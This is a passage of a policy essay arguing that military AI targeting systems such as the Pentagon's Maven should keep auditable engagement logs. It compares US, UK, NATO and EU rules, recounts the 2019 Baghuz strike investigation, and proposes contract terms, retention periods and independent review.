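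CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Maven would then have to meet the directive's standard for auditability. But record-keeping would depend on a definition that officials have struggled to settle. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. It would be simpler to require a record from any software that contributes to a strike, whatever the department calls it.

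The Pentagon's AI ethical principles apply to all of the department's AI. The "traceable" principle requires "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation". Almost all of this concerns how developers build a system, so an official could follow it faithfully and still be unable to say whether Maven had proposed a particular building as a target.

The directive may soon change. The White House's June order for faster AI adoption, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the department 90 days to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no new text appears to be public. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to ask how the department would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced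 human judgement over the use of force.

The memorandum requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Officials can enforce this security rule only if they know which version is running and what changed. A list of versions and approvals would help them do so, and investigators could use it in a later inquiry.

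The memorandum is less helpful on accountability. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that the memorandum places responsibility in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The accountability section covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, but does not mention people harmed in strikes.

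### Britain, NATO and the rules compared

The British equivalent is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, which the ministry calls the principal policy framework for adopting AI responsibly. It applies to decision-support tools as well as weapons, and it marks compulsory rules with "must" and recommended practice with "should".

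One compulsory rule is that any product made with the help of AI, such as a document or an image, must carry a statement that AI was used. If American forces had followed such a rule at al-Qaim and copied the statement into their strike files, CENTCOM could have answered the journalists' question. For high-risk products, the person who answers for the risk should also have access to information on how the AI was developed, used and checked.

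JSP 936 is less strict about documentation, which staff "should" produce and retain under existing software policy. Its cover note calls the publication an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools are unfinished. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Records management policy* makes "Everyone in Defence" responsible for capturing digital records. That is sensible for emails and reports, but busy targeting staff can easily assume somebody else is capturing the records.

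NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including one on explainability and traceability. The principles apply to decision support too, but they are political commitments and let the alliance and its members decide how to meet them.

| Text | Operative words | Does it bind? | Does it cover decision support? | Does it specify a record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" | Yes, within the department | Not if the software is outside a weapon system | No engagement log or retention period |
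| Pentagon traceability principle | "transparent and auditable methodologies" | Yes, as department policy | Yes | Design documents, not decisions |
| US AI strategy, 2026 | "AI-first warfighting force" | Yes, as orders to officials | Yes | No |
| UK JSP 936 | "must clearly state that AI has been used" | Yes, where it uses "must" | Yes | A label on products; other documentation under existing policy |
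| NATO principles | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | No | Yes | No |
| UN talks | "a set of elements of an instrument" | Not yet | Doubtful | Drafting is only beginning |

The phrase quoted from the American strategy comes from Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”*, which describes the strategy's focus on warfighting, intelligence and the department's own administration. All six texts are compatible with good record-keeping, and a conscientious programme manager could cite most of them to support it. But a manager who is short of money or time can drop the log without clearly breaking any of them.

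### The European Union requires logs, but not from armies

The EU AI Act is more specific. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The organisations that make and use them must normally keep the logs for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

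That list is short, but it links the machine's output to named human reviewers. CENTCOM apparently could not make that link for the strike at al-Qaim. When the rules apply, a civilian authority that uses AI to identify a face in a crowd will have a clearer legal duty to keep records than an air force that uses AI to choose which building to bomb.

The high-risk rules are not yet in force, though the Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement and critical infrastructure. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same date. The rules for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices start in 2028.

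The Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It does apply if a company sells the same system for both civilian and military use, or if the police later use an army's system. A company that sells surveillance software to border guards will therefore have to build a logger. An army buying the military version could ask the company to leave the logger on, and the company could not easily claim that this was technically difficult.

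Six months is far too short a time for a military to keep its logs. Journalists asked about AI in the al-Qaim strike two years after it happened, and an army that deleted its logs after six months would have had none left to check.

### Maven becomes permanent as the reviewers leave

In 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a program of record, which gave it an established place in the department's long-term budget. Temporary projects tend to put off record-keeping because they may not last, but a program of record has a stable office to answer for it and managers who can fund an archive over several years. The adoption was therefore a good opportunity to require Maven to keep an identifier linking each detection to any strike that used it.

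Nothing public shows that the Pentagon did this. A program of record needs approved funding and requirements, but those requirements don't automatically include an engagement log. Permanent funding also brings more users and recommendations, and so more decisions that may later need review.

Over the same period, the Pentagon dismantled most of the programme that would have done the reviewing. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had approved the action plan for it in August 2022, after the mistaken strike in Kabul and newspaper investigations of earlier strikes. The plan placed civilian-harm specialists in the commands, created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and called for a common system to manage data on civilian harm. Congress wrote the centre into law that December.

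Turse reported in July 2026 that under Hegseth, CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one and the department had scrapped a records database. Without a shared database, an analyst investigating a strike in Iraq may never learn that the same software made the same mistake in Syria. Allegations also go unexamined without staff to assess them. If a command received 200 allegations in a year and each took 40 hours to assess, ten people working 1,600 hours a year each would finish in six months, while one person would need five years.

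The administration argues that extra offices slow down the forces and that commanders are already responsible for what their units do. Commanders do have advantages as investigators, since they can read the classified files, order witnesses to talk and correct a fault the same day. The Vincennes inquiry stayed inside the chain of command and still corrected the Pentagon's first account. But it had the ship's tapes, and the loss of the airliner drew worldwide attention. In less visible cases, an investigation depends on whether anyone with authority wants one.

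### Baghuz, 2019: footage without an investigation

On 18 March 2019 American aircraft bombed a crowd of people near Baghuz, the last Syrian town held by Islamic State. A drone filmed the attack in high definition, and staff at an air operations centre in Qatar watched it live. The New York Times, which revealed the case in November 2021, reported that some of them thought they had just seen dozens of women and children die.

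Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer at the centre, told the units involved to preserve the video and other evidence. He reported the strike as a possible war crime and asked the Air Force's criminal investigators to take the case. According to the Times, an officer at the investigators' office replied that they probably would not, because they usually looked into civilian casualties only when they expected heavy media attention or a local outcry. Meanwhile, the unit that had called in the strike assessed its own conduct and found it lawful.

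Korsak then went to the Pentagon's inspector general. An evaluator in that office pursued the case, but the Times reported that the office's report did not mention the strike. Korsak also alleged that a unit had made false entries in its strike log to conceal what had happened. If he was right, an inspector with the log but not the video would have been misled.

After the Times published its investigation, Austin ordered a review under General Michael Garrett. In May 2022, 38 months after the strike, the Pentagon announced that Garrett had found the commander did not break the law of war. Garrett also found that several levels of command had failed to follow reporting rules, which delayed the case. He counted 52 fighters and four civilians among the dead. CENTCOM had earlier said it could not determine whether about 60 of the dead were civilians.

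The footage therefore doesn't prove a crime, and people who watched the same events disagreed about what they saw. That disagreement was a good reason for an independent investigator to examine the video in 2019. Neither the speed of the strike nor jamming prevented this. The evidence existed, and somebody had tried to preserve it within hours. But the criminal investigators could decline the case and nobody had to publish a result, which better recording equipment would not have changed.

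### Putting the record into the contract

When armies buy software, they can require it to make records it otherwise never would. The contract should specify what the record contains, how the system reports gaps in it, and how long the supplier keeps old versions. The government should own the logs and be able to read them without the supplier's software. Otherwise, investigators might need the supplier's permission or technical help to read logs about a fault in the supplier's own product.

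The buyer should test the record-keeping requirement before accepting delivery, because an untested requirement is easily forgotten. Testers could stage simulated engagements, cutting the power in some and jamming the link in others. An evaluator who did not watch the tests would then have to work out from the record alone what the system detected, what it recommended, which version ran and who approved the attack.

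If the records from 300 such trials are all complete, the buyer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of records would be incomplete under the same conditions. Thirty trials without a failure would show only that the rate is probably below 10 per cent. The trials will not cover every wartime condition, but they would quickly expose a logger that stops recording whenever the radio stops working. Withholding part of the payment until the system passes would give the supplier a strong reason to fix such faults.

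Suppliers may object that this raises prices and keeps out small companies. That is a fair concern for cheap attack drones, where a sealed launch file may be all that an army can reasonably demand. The objection is weaker for a large command system such as Maven. The buyer can also state what a reviewer must be able to find out and let companies compete over how to provide it.

### Keeping records long enough and locking them in time

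An air-defence computer that logs 72 megabytes an hour would produce about 631 gigabytes in a year of running continuously, or 6.3 terabytes in ten years. At an assumed $50 a terabyte, the equipment to store three copies of the ten-year log would cost less than $1,000. Classified storage costs far more because it needs secure buildings and cleared staff, but even fifty times that amount would be a small fraction of the price of a missile battery.

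Ten years of continuous video at 5 megabits a second would fill 197 terabytes for each camera, so an army could sensibly keep decision records for ten years and routine video for a few months. It should keep video of every use of a weapon for as long as the decision record, since those clips take up little space. International criminal law sets no time limit on prosecuting war crimes, so files on suspected war crimes should have no deletion date.

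Deletion should also stop automatically when someone reports possible harm. At Baghuz, preserving the records depended on one lawyer who happened to be on duty and was willing to anger his superiors. Software can do this more reliably by comparing the date and place of each allegation with the strike log and locking every record from, say, a day either side and within two kilometres. Locking some unrelated records is acceptable because they take up little storage, and a missed match may mean losing the only copy of the evidence. Unlocking the records should require approval from an official outside the unit.

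Some allegations will arrive after the routine video has been deleted, because survivors may have no telephone or may fear reprisals. Other events can trigger the lock on deletion sooner, such as a missing friendly aircraft or a damage assessment showing that a missile hit something other than its intended target. Automatic locking would also protect officers from suspicion that they deleted files to hide a mistake.

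### Reviewers with clearances and summaries for everyone else

Arranging access to records is harder than storing them, because governments have secrets to protect. A full strike record may reveal an informant, the range of a sensor or information that an ally shared on condition of secrecy. Publishing every record would be reckless, but that doesn't justify withholding records from a reviewer with the right clearance.

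An effective reviewer would need to copy records directly, without asking the unit under review to select them, and would need protection from dismissal for unwelcome findings. Inspectors general have some of these powers, but President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A reviewer who reports to a committee of the legislature as well as to the defence minister would be harder to silence.

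Australia provides an encouraging but slow precedent. The inspector-general of its armed forces spent more than four years investigating special forces in Afghanistan, largely in secret. In November 2020 the government published a redacted report that found credible information about the unlawful killing of 39 people. The public learned the main conclusions, although much of the evidence remained classified.

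Most cases need a much shorter document. A one-page summary could give the date and place of the strike, the number of dead, the cause of any mistake and what the force has changed. It should also state whether software proposed or ranked the target, and "unknown" should be a permitted answer. If a command had to answer "unknown" 30 times in a year, Congress would have good reason to ask why its records did not contain the answer.

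Saying whether AI was used in a strike two years earlier would reveal very little, especially since CENTCOM's own technology chief has already discussed Maven's role in public. Officials might object that revealing the use of AI helps the enemy, and a detailed account of how Maven recognises launchers certainly could.

People who expect punishment write less down. The US Air Force deals with this problem after crashes by running two investigations. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality so that it can quickly learn how to prevent another accident, and a separate accident board prepares a report for the public. Armies could treat mistaken strikes the same way, provided confidentiality covers only what witnesses tell the safety board. Both boards should receive the automatic logs, and prosecutors should be able to obtain them too.

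None of this has to delay an attack, because the reviewers start work afterwards. A review does take up the time of officers who may still be fighting, and a complicated case can reasonably last a year. A fixed deadline for an interim summary would limit the delay without forcing investigators to guess. Ninety days is realistic, since the Pentagon explained both the Vincennes shooting and the Kabul strike well within that time. If investigators need longer, they can publish what they have established and give a date for the rest. Under this rule, the Pentagon would have had to publish an interim account of Minab by the end of May.
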